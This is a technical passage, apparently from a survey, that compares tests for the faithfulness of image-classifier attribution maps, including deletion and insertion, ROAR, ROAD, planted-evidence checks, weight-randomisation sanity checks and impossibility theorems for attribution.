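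The 2015 comparison used 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two scene collections, MIT Places and SUN397. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the largest area on all three, followed by the deconvnet and then gradient maps. On SUN397, gradient maps did worse than a random order.

The researchers blamed the mismatch between SUN397 and the network's training images, which came only from MIT Places. They argued that the network's slopes were unreliable around the unfamiliar SUN397 photographs, and that the other two methods depend less on local slopes. This argument is now weaker for relevance propagation. The epsilon rule did slightly better here than the alpha-beta rule, and Ancona and colleagues later proved that in ReLU networks the epsilon rule amounts to gradient times input when ε is small. Multiplying by the pixel value and keeping the sign may therefore explain part of relevance propagation's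 advantage.

All five researchers had also worked on the paper that introduced relevance propagation. They denied that the test favoured their method, because the test doesn't use the conservation rule on which relevance propagation is based. They thought the test put their method at a slight disadvantage, because the method treats a score of 0 as complete uncertainty, which is not what 0 means in a network with many classes. Their denial is reasonable with respect to the formula, but the test measures the effect of removing evidence, and they themselves say that sensitivity analysis addresses a slightly different problem.

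Most later studies report two curves that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE. For deletion, one replaces the pixels with a baseline image, highest-ranked first. For insertion, one starts from the baseline and reveals the pixels in the same order. Each score is the average class probability along the way:

deletion = (1/N) · Σ_k f(photograph with the top k pixels replaced)

insertion = (1/N) · Σ_k f(baseline with the top k pixels revealed)

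Both sums run from k = 1 to N, the number of pixels. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

The two scores can disagree about the same map. Suppose a map of the extended toy classifier ranks the fretboard first, the background second and the pickups last. Its insertion score is a perfect 1, because the fretboard alone is enough. Its deletion score is 2/3, worse than the 1/3 for a map that ranks the background last, so only deletion shows that the map undervalues the pickups.

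### Retraining after removal

A photograph with hundreds of grey or random patches is unlike anything in the training set, so a fall in the score may reflect the damage rather than the loss of evidence. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was still there, and the first network had failed because it had not been trained on such images.

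In the remove and retrain (ROAR) test, researchers remove the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest from every training and test image, train new networks from scratch and measure their accuracy. The better the map, the lower this accuracy should be.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tested ROAR (remove and retrain) on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. The test used the worst possible ranking, with the four informative features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly anyway, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

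The main experiment used ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird photographs) and Food-101 (food photographs). Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each altered data set. The table gives the accuracy after they removed the top-ranked 90% of pixels, so lower is better.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random order | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 44.33% | 69.58% |
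| Gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

The edge detector does not use the network, yet its ranking beat those from the gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients. Both did far better than a random ranking.

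The handling of signs explains part of this result, which is often read as showing that the basic methods are worthless. Hooker and colleagues ranked the signed values, so pixels with strongly negative derivatives came last, although the network responds to them just as strongly as to those at the top. Their ImageNet figures fit this explanation. Networks trained on only the top-ranked tenth of the pixels in the gradient map reached 67.63% accuracy, and those trained on only the bottom-ranked tenth reached 66.75%, both better than networks trained on a random tenth. When Hooker and colleagues removed the sign by squaring the single maps before ranking, the maps did slightly better than a random order.

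Squaring alone doesn't explain the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, whereas the others removed pixels scattered across the image. A network can often recover the information in a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't recover a whole object, such as a bird, from the background.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) tested how much the shape of the removed area matters. The researchers removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of 200 kinds of bird. With half the image gone, the retrained networks reached 70.99% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28.15% when they formed a rectangle. With 90% gone, the figures were 61.95% and 5.33%. ROAR treats a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of a better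 explanation, so it would rate the random rectangle highly, although its position had nothing to do with any network.

They then blurred existing attribution maps with a Gaussian filter and ran ROAR again. Blurring uses only the numbers in the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three data sets. Grad-CAM was the main exception, because its maps are already coarse. Differences between methods followed the same pattern. In each data set, the smoothness of the removed area accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in the retrained networks' accuracy.

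*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar pattern two years earlier. In its ROAR test on CIFAR-10, accuracy did not fall for integrated gradients or guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did much better than both, and slightly better than the paper's own method. After smoothing, the paper's maps did about as well as Grad-CAM.

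Song and colleagues also constructed a two-pixel case in which the label depends only on the first pixel. One map correctly shows which pixel each model relies on, which for half the models is the second. Another map highlights the first pixel for every model. ROAR gives this map a better score because removing the first pixel always destroys the information about the label. The test therefore partly measures where the information lies in the data, so a map can score well without describing the model.

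A related problem is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the map describes. Suppose a network recognises electric guitars only by their fretboards, and a map correctly shows this. When ROAR removes the fretboards, the retrained network can learn to use the pickups instead, so its accuracy hardly changes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the redundant evidence, but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. They also expect accuracy to drop suddenly once all copies of the redundant evidence are gone. Neither argument justifies concluding from steady accuracy that a map was wrong.

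### Filling the gaps more naturally

ROAR has a further flaw, which makes good maps look bad. If a map marks a bird-shaped area and the test paints it grey, the retrained network can learn to recognise the bird from the shape of the grey area. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a network on the black-and-white masks alone. With masks from one method, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images.

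Their solution is to hide the holes. Remove and debias, or ROAD, estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

missing pixel = 1/6 · (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 · (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels from their exact relation to the pixels around them.

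ROAD's filling made the test's results more consistent. If an attribution method is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are removed first. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, these two versions of the test ranked eight attribution methods in unrelated orders, with a rank correlation of −0.01. ROAD's filling raised this to 0.61. SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients had been the worst of four related methods when the most relevant pixels were removed first and the best when the least relevant were. With ROAD's filling, it was the best in both versions.

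The new filling also made retraining largely unnecessary. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and 0.94 when the least relevant were. Skipping the retraining cut the time for testing one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

Smooth maps still have an advantage under ROAD. When Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment with ROAD, blurring improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more than with ROAR. They advise against ranking methods by these scores alone, though they don't reject either test, and suggest reporting each map's smoothness next to its score. The evidence that ROAD hides the removed pixels is also incomplete. Rong and colleagues showed that a small network had trouble spotting filled pixels when the missing pixels were chosen at random. But a map that marks a whole object leaves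 one large hole, and averaging neighbours across it produces a smooth area that may be much easier to notice.

### Do the tests favour methods that alter images?

RISE gives a pixel a high value if the class probability tends to be high when the pixel is visible. The insertion test measures how high the class probability rises as the top-ranked pixels become visible. Because these quantities are so similar, a good insertion score for RISE is partly a sign that it used enough masks. A gradient map doesn't have this advantage because it describes the effect of tiny changes in pixel values.

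Some recent methods optimise the test score directly. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained a separate network, AHA, to produce attribution maps with low deletion scores and high insertion scores. Sorting pixels has no useful derivative, since a small change in the map usually leaves the order unchanged and occasionally swaps two pixels. They replaced the sorting with a smooth approximation, in which each region belongs partly to several ranks, so that backpropagation could improve the maps. During training they ranked regions instead of single pixels, because AHA might otherwise have learned to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, much as an adversarial attack does.

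AHA was compared with other methods on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, as the classifier. The scores are averages over black, grey and blurred baselines.

| Method | How it works | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | gradients | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |
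| Integrated gradients | gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| LeGrad | gradients of attention | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.006 |
| ViT-CX | alters the image | 0.175 | 0.571 | 0.860 |
| Transformer Input Sampling | drops patches | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| Metric-Driven Attributions | optimises the test for each image | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
| AHA | trained on the test | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three extra steps | also optimises for each image | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

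The method that optimised these scores directly, both in training and again on each photograph, scored best. Altering the image isn't enough for a good score. ViT-CX does this but performed about as well as LeGrad, which needs only gradients and took less than a hundredth of the time. Results also depend on the kind of network. On ConvNeXt Small, a recent convolutional network, Grad-CAM had a higher insertion score (0.627) than AHA with its three extra steps (0.608), but AHA did much better on deletion, where lower is better (0.158 against 0.275).

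Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for explanation quality. To check that AHA had not merely learned to do well on its own training objective, they also ran ROAD on 5,000 photographs. With the most relevant pixels removed first, AHA scored 0.160, Transformer Input Sampling 0.169, Metric-Driven Attributions 0.189 and ViT-CX 0.201, where lower is better. This supports AHA, but the evidence is not very independent because ROAD also removes pixels.

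A second comparison from 2026 shows that a small change in the test can change how the methods rank. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) propose SEAMS, which searches for a small area that is enough to preserve the network's output. They ran two tests on ViT-B/16. In the first, they replaced pixels with the average colour, from least to most relevant, and averaged the class probability over the course of the removal. In the second, they kept only the top-ranked 10% of pixels and filled in the rest with ROAD's interpolation. Higher scores are better in both tests.

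| Method | Removing the least relevant first | Keeping the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 74.2 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 42.8 |
| Extremal perturbations | 55.7 | 23.7 |
| AttnLRP | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 | 51.0 |
| Gradient times input | 41.7 | 27.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 40.2 | 14.3 |

SEAMS, iGOS++ and extremal perturbations all search for a mask by altering the image. In the first test, extremal perturbations did slightly better than integrated gradients. In the second, integrated gradients scored more than twice as high. So the advantage of methods that alter the image depends on whether each method's search resembles the test.

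SEAMS ranked first in both tests, and the second test is close to the goal of its search. Its score still depends on a detail that has little to do with faithfulness. When Trędowicz and colleagues cut the search from 500 steps to 50, the score for keeping the top 10% of pixels rose from 73.1 to 79.6. They explain that a longer search produces a smaller mask, which ranks fewer pixels, while the test always keeps a tenth of the image. A map closer to the smallest sufficient area can therefore score lower.

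*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) found that the ranking of the methods also depends on how much of the image is missing. It compared Grad-CAM with RISE and occlusion on 100 ImageNet classes. RISE and occlusion did best while less than 20% of the pixels were missing, the methods were similar at 40% to 60%, and Grad-CAM overtook occlusion beyond 60%. The paper suggests that RISE and occlusion can identify pixels that count against the class, so removing those pixels first raises accuracy. Grad-CAM sets negative values to 0, so it can't tell such pixels from neutral ones. This explanation makes sense only if the least relevant pixels were removed first, but the paper describes removing the most relevant ones first. Because of this contradiction, the result is weak evidence for either family of methods.

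### A breast MRI study with four kinds of removal

The choice of fill value also matters for medical images. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran the deletion test on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They used 116 scans and four ways of removing a patch. Three methods filled the patch with black, white or the scan's lowest intensity, respectively. The fourth, attention masking, left the image unchanged but stopped the transformer from using the patch.

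Lower scores are better. "Gradient rollout" is attention rollout with gradients added to make it class-specific, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

| Ranking | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
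| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method was barely distinguishable from a random order and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random, but both were clearly better than random with attention masking. The black and white values lay far outside the range of real scans, so almost any patch painted in them disrupted the network, wherever it was. The removal method also changed whether Grad-CAM or gradient rollout came out ahead, but this finding is weaker than the change relative to random because the differences were small and the confidence intervals overlapped.

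Poolpol and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM succeeded partly because it uses the class, which raw attention maps ignore. To make the comparison fairer, they averaged each Grad-CAM map over all three classes, using the absolute values of the gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion score with attention masking then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random and worse than the 0.407 of the last layer's attention weights. A benchmark that compares Grad-CAM with raw attention therefore measures both how well each method finds relevant patches and whether it can distinguish evidence for one class from evidence for another.

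The study covers one task and one network, so its ranking may not carry over to other networks. The network was right in only 57% of cases, but this doesn't invalidate the test, since a map should be as faithful to a poor classifier as to a good one. Attention masking works only on transformers.

### Planting the evidence

Tests that remove pixels compare maps without establishing what a correct map would look like. Researchers can address this by planting a mark in the training images of one class, confirming that the network relies on it, and checking whether the map highlights it.

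Schinagl and colleagues used a small white circle as the planted evidence. They trained ViT-B/16 for one more pass through ImageNet, with the circle added to every training image of the class "sunglasses". They picked this class because the network recognised it poorly, so a shortcut would have a large effect. Afterwards, the network correctly classified every test image of sunglasses that contained the circle.

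The next test used AHA, which had been trained on the original network without any examples of the circle. Its first maps highlighted the usual features of the class instead of the circle. The extra steps, which use the altered network's gradients, gradually moved the highlighted area to the circle.

Schinagl and colleagues present this as a success for the extra steps, which it is, at least in the examples they show. It also reveals a serious weakness of AHA without those steps. That version computes its map from the photograph and the class name, without running the classifier, so it would give the same map for the original and altered networks even though they rely on different evidence. Yet it had beaten integrated gradients on both deletion and insertion, so a high score on one network doesn't guarantee that a method's maps will reflect changes to the network.

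The best-known test of this kind for plain gradients uses BlockMNIST, a data set built from handwritten digits. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli designed it for *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) so that they knew in advance which part of each image carried the information about the label. The gradients of ordinary networks did not reliably highlight that part. The researchers proved that ordinary training on such data leads to this failure in networks with one hidden layer. Gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted the informative part more reliably.

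They found the same contrast on four image classification benchmarks with DiffROAR, a variant of the retraining test. For ordinary networks, gradient size could be a very poor guide to the features that distinguish the classes, but for adversarially trained networks it was a reasonably good one. This agrees with the cleaner gradient maps of adversarially trained networks.

Garreau and Mardaoui's artificial shape detector is a test case for LIME with a known answer. The weight LIME gave each superpixel shrank quickly as the shape covered more superpixels. A planted mark is therefore easy for LIME when it fits inside one superpixel and much harder when it is large or spread out.

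Occlusion should highlight the white circle in photographs where the network needs it to recognise the sunglasses. Where the sunglasses are enough on their own, covering the circle may change nothing, just as covering the fretboard changes nothing in the saturated toy classifier. The occlusion map would then be blank at the circle, which is correct for a method that hides one region at a time, but someone looking for shortcuts would miss this one.

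Computer-generated scenes allow more varied tests than a single mark. In the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, for example, a network answers questions about simple objects, and the objects that each correct answer depends on are known. The network may have used other objects, so a map that correctly shows what it used can still get a low score, as in the localisation test of Simonyan and colleagues.

The circle has a similar but milder problem. Perfect accuracy on sunglasses with circles is good evidence that the network uses the circle, but adding the circle to photographs of other objects would be a more direct check. If the network then classifies those photographs as sunglasses, a map for that class should highlight the circle, because the photographs contain no sunglasses. A compact white circle is about the simplest evidence a map could highlight, so a method that passes may still fail on a texture,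 a colour cast or a combination of several parts.

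## Whether a map depends on what the model has learned

Most methods, unlike AHA without its extra steps, run the classifier to make a map, but that doesn't guarantee that the classifier's training affects the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed checking this directly by destroying what the network has learned and seeing whether the map changes.

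### Random weights and shuffled labels

In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer that produces the class scores and working down towards the pixels. After each step, they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. They did this in 17 steps on Inception v3, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others.

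In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of them. Such a network has memorised arbitrary labels and does no better than chance on new images. If a map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network was trained on real or shuffled diagnoses, the map can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

| Method | Weights randomised from the top | Labels shuffled |
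|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | changes | changes, with more disconnected areas |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | signs change, outlines remain | signs change, outlines remain |
| Guided backpropagation | hardly changes | changes somewhat, but still covers most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM also hardly changed when the weights were random. How much Grad-CAM's own maps changed depends on the measure of similarity. On Inception, they stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's maps did, as measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch.

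In an integrated gradients map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. But when the signs of the attribution values were included, the map's rank correlation with the original fell to about 0 almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The bird's outline came from the photograph. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the image's structure still dominated the result.

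### The edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness with a fixed formula. It uses no training data or classifier, so it can't explain a classification. Yet its output looked very similar to some attribution maps, especially those of guided backpropagation, and often marked parts of the object that seemed relevant to the class. Someone who finds a map convincing because it traces the bird would find the edge detector's output convincing too.

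Even a plain gradient can act as an edge detector in a network that has learned nothing. Take a row of pixels and a network that slides one random filter along it, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Suppose the filter's weights are −1 for the left neighbour, −1 for the pixel itself and 3 for the right neighbour. The row changes from bright to dim in the middle and continues unchanged at both ends:

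| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ReLU at this position | on | on | off | off | on | on |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

Away from the edge, all the ReLUs are on and the gradient is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 on both the bright and dim sides. Near the edge, some ReLUs switch off and the gradient takes other values, so the edge appears in the map. Adebayo and colleagues derived this for a network with a single convolutional layer and suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

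### Replies to the tests

An early version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that random networks gave maps similar to those of trained ones. In a reply that adds *A Note about* to the start of that title, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed that integrated gradients passes the weight test if one compares signed maps instead of absolute values. The final paper reports both comparisons, and I think both matter. The signed values depend on the weights, but a reader who sees only a heatmap of absolute values may not notice that the network has changed.

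The choice of images also affects the result. In a photograph of one object on a plain background, the edges and the evidence for the label are in the same place, so a map might highlight the object for either reason. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, separated the two by putting two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and training one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. With both the gradient and guided backpropagation, the maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from the maps of a random network. Guided backpropagation can therefore reflect training when training teaches the network to ignore part of the image. Its maps of ordinary photographs still barely change when the weights are randomized, which fits Nie and colleagues' proof that the method partly reconstructs its input.

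The most thorough criticism comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They found that guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did worse than gradients in the weight test but clearly better in a deletion test, which blurred the 30 highest-ranked regions. Several of these researchers had helped develop relevance propagation and so had an interest in the outcome, but readers can check their two main arguments independently.

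One argument is that the test rewards noise. Part of the SSIM formula compares the patterns in two maps A and B:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Imagine a method that ignores the network and returns new random numbers every time. The covariance of two such maps is about 0. If each has a variance of 0.05 and C is 0.0009, this part of the formula is 0.0009 / 0.1009, or about 0.009, where identical maps would get 1. A useless method therefore gets an almost perfect score for sensitivity to the weights. Gradient maps are noisy, so they get some of the same advantage.

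The other argument is that a correct map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers remain intact. If these don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of equal size, and the next layer has random weights. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit in that layer. In networks with skip connections, part of the signal bypasses the random layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a 34-layer residual network, the relevance map hardly changed. The class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, so a completely different map would have been wrong.

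Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanations. They object to ranking methods by how much their maps change, and would use the randomization test only to check whether the maps change at all. I agree. A map that stays the same when the weights are randomized is no use for debugging the network, but a change doesn't show that the map is faithful, since it could also be noise.

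Later versions haven't removed this limit. Sriram and Conati (2023) added the missing pass mark in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*. They randomise one layer at a time, count an SSIM below 0.99 as a change, and average the changes over layers and images. A method is sensitive on a data set if the average of 1 − SSIM is at least 0.01. This pass mark is low, and random noise would pass easily. A method would also pass if randomising one layer out of ten lowered the SSIM to 0.8 and randomising the other nine had no effect, because the average would be 0.02.

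The choice of measure also matters. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of a vision transformer that produces its own attribution map. The maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means they are proportional, but their rankings of the patches were negatively correlated. Their top 10% of patches had an overlap of 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the two-patch maps (0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.9) rank the patches in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

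LIME can pass the weight test for a trivial reason. *Playing the network backward* randomised every convolutional and linear layer of a 50-layer residual network. Hiding superpixels then no longer affected the output, so LIME and KernelSHAP returned the same value everywhere, which the paper counts as a similarity of 0. That map is correct for such a network, but it is little evidence of how well LIME explains a trained one.

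### Shifting the input

A map can also change when it should stay the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that give the same answer for every picture. The first reads handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second reads the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so its values run from −1 to 0. Its weights are identical, and only the biases in its first layer differ. If a unit has weights w and bias b_1, and the shift adds m to the image, the new bias is

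b_2 = b_1 − w·m

The shift adds w·m to the unit's input and the new bias subtracts it, so all later computation is unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the maps should also be unchanged, a requirement they call input invariance.

The toy classifier shows which methods meet it. With weak evidence for both the fretboard and the pickups, the input is (0.3, 0.3) and the output is 0.6. In the shifted version the input is (−0.7, −0.7), and the adjusted bias keeps the output at 0.6. Each part gets the following credit:

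| Method | Original values | Shifted values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, "nothing present" as baseline | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A baseline of zeros means that both parts are absent in the original values but fully present in the shifted values. With the shifted values, the output is 0.4 lower than it would be with complete evidence, and integrated gradients divides this −0.4 equally between the two parts.

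Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern with digits. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient times input gave different maps, as did integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros and a form of relevance propagation that uses zero as its reference. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data, which moves with the shift. Whether SmoothGrad's maps match depends on the method it averages.

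If the shift differs from pixel to pixel, a uniformly dark baseline fails too. Shifting the baseline along with the images fixes this, because integrated gradients depends on the difference between the two. So I read the result as a warning about baselines more than as a defect in the method. Choosing the wrong baseline is easy because many image classifiers subtract the average colour from a photograph before processing it, so an array of zeros represents that average colour rather than black.

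Guided backpropagation passes this test but does badly on the one with random weights, so neither test can replace the other. Kindermans and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately alter a map without changing the predictions.

### Seeds, patch sizes and sample counts

Users have to choose settings even for a single network and photograph. *SAM*, the study by Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen that found that LIME's maps change with the random seed, measured the effect of such choices on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average SSIM between a reference map and maps made with one setting changed. "Learned mask" is Fong and Vedaldi's method, used here with blurring.

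| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | ResNet-50, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Learned mask: random seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad: number of noisy copies | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sliding square: 5 to 53 pixels wide | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Sliding square: one pixel wider or narrower | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

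The SmoothGrad row, like the differences between seeds, mostly reflects estimation error, since more copies give a better estimate of the same average. It suggests that the usual 50 copies are too few for ordinary networks if the exact numbers matter, even where the map looks stable.

Changing the width of the occluding square changes what the map measures. Bansal and colleagues tested this with a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels gave a blank map because enough of the ball remained visible. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger squares made the highlighted area grow well beyond it. The right width depends on the size of the object, which the user may not know.

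Average scores can hide this instability. Over the whole data set, changing the number of superpixels shifted LIME's average insertion score 130 times as much as changing the seed did. The average score could therefore be almost the same for every seed even if the maps of individual photographs differed considerably.

Bansal and colleagues also warn that smoothing can make two different networks look alike. As they averaged over a larger number of noisy copies, SmoothGrad's maps of an ordinary network grew more similar to the plain gradient maps of its adversarially trained counterpart, reaching up to about 1.4 times the original similarity. But Binder and colleagues showed that noise lowers SSIM, so removing noise would raise the similarity even if the underlying patterns became no more alike.

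*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) proposes that hiding the regions that matter most to the prediction should also change the map most. To test this, Tan masked random groups of superpixels 5,000 times per image and recorded how much the prediction and the map changed. This gave two rankings of the superpixels, and the score is the rank correlation between them.

On handwritten digits, almost all methods averaged above 0.6. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, relevance propagation fell from 0.609 to −0.012 and Grad-CAM scored 0.052, while DeepLIFT did best at 0.351. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM did well and DeepLIFT did poorly. No method was consistent across data sets and networks. Tan left out LIME because of its computing time.

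I doubt that the score measures faithfulness. A linear model's gradient stays the same whichever region we hide, but its prediction changes. The two rankings would therefore be unrelated, and the gradient would score about 0 even though it describes the model's slopes exactly. Tan also found that the scores on ImageNet roughly matched 21 people's ratings of the maps, but those people were judging by intuition and might have rated an edge detector's maps just as highly.

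### What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

The problems so far concern particular methods and settings. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit for every method that is linear and satisfies the completeness axiom. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

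They ask whether such an attribution reveals what happens when one input changes moderately and the others stay fixed. For example, would brightening this pixel raise the score? Does the output respond to a watermark on an X-ray at all? The theorem needs two assumptions:

- **The baseline lies outside the range of interest.** If the question is about brightness values between 0.5 and 0.7, the baseline must include values beyond that range. A black baseline usually does.
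- **The model could be almost any function.** It must be possible for the model to behave in any of the ways under consideration near the photograph and to follow a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

Suppose two models each take a single pixel as input, with a baseline of 0 and a pixel value of 0.6. Model A's output rises from 0 to 0.4 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.5, then rises with a slope of 1. Model B's output rises from 0 to 0.6 over the same range, then falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at 0.6, so completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 for both, even though brightening the pixel raises A's output and lowers B's.

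Conversely, if A started at 0.3 instead of 0 and still reached 0.4 at 0.5, it would behave exactly as before around 0.6, but its attribution would be 0.2.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that one can build such pairs for any attribution value and any two kinds of local behaviour. They state the consequence in the language of statistical tests. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the attribution whether the output rises or falls. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models of the first kind, and its sensitivity is the lowest among models of the second kind. Then

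specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attribution alone can do better on this measure.

This is a worst case over all possible models, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons not to count on attributions being more reliable for trained networks. They proved that for simple curves of the form ax^n − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time under mild conditions. They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and changed single inputs by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on the three image data sets.

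The image result is discouraging, but it covers only small pictures and single pixels, whereas people usually read a heatmap by region. The theorem does extend to groups of inputs. It doesn't show that integrated gradients fails to divide the difference between the photograph and the baseline correctly. In the example, 0.5 is the right amount for both models, but it is a mistake to read it as a prediction of what changing the pixel would do.

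*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. Suppose fretboards and pickups always appear together. One network may rely more on fretboards, while an equally accurate one relies more on pickups. Using the same ranking for both networks would misdescribe one of them, unless the ranking left the pair unranked.

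### Questions that remain answerable

Some narrower questions about local behaviour have reliable answers. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any model with a gradient at a given input, the gradient shows whether the output responds to a small enough change in that input. Complete and linear methods can fail even for such small changes, because their attributions also depend on what the model does near the baseline.

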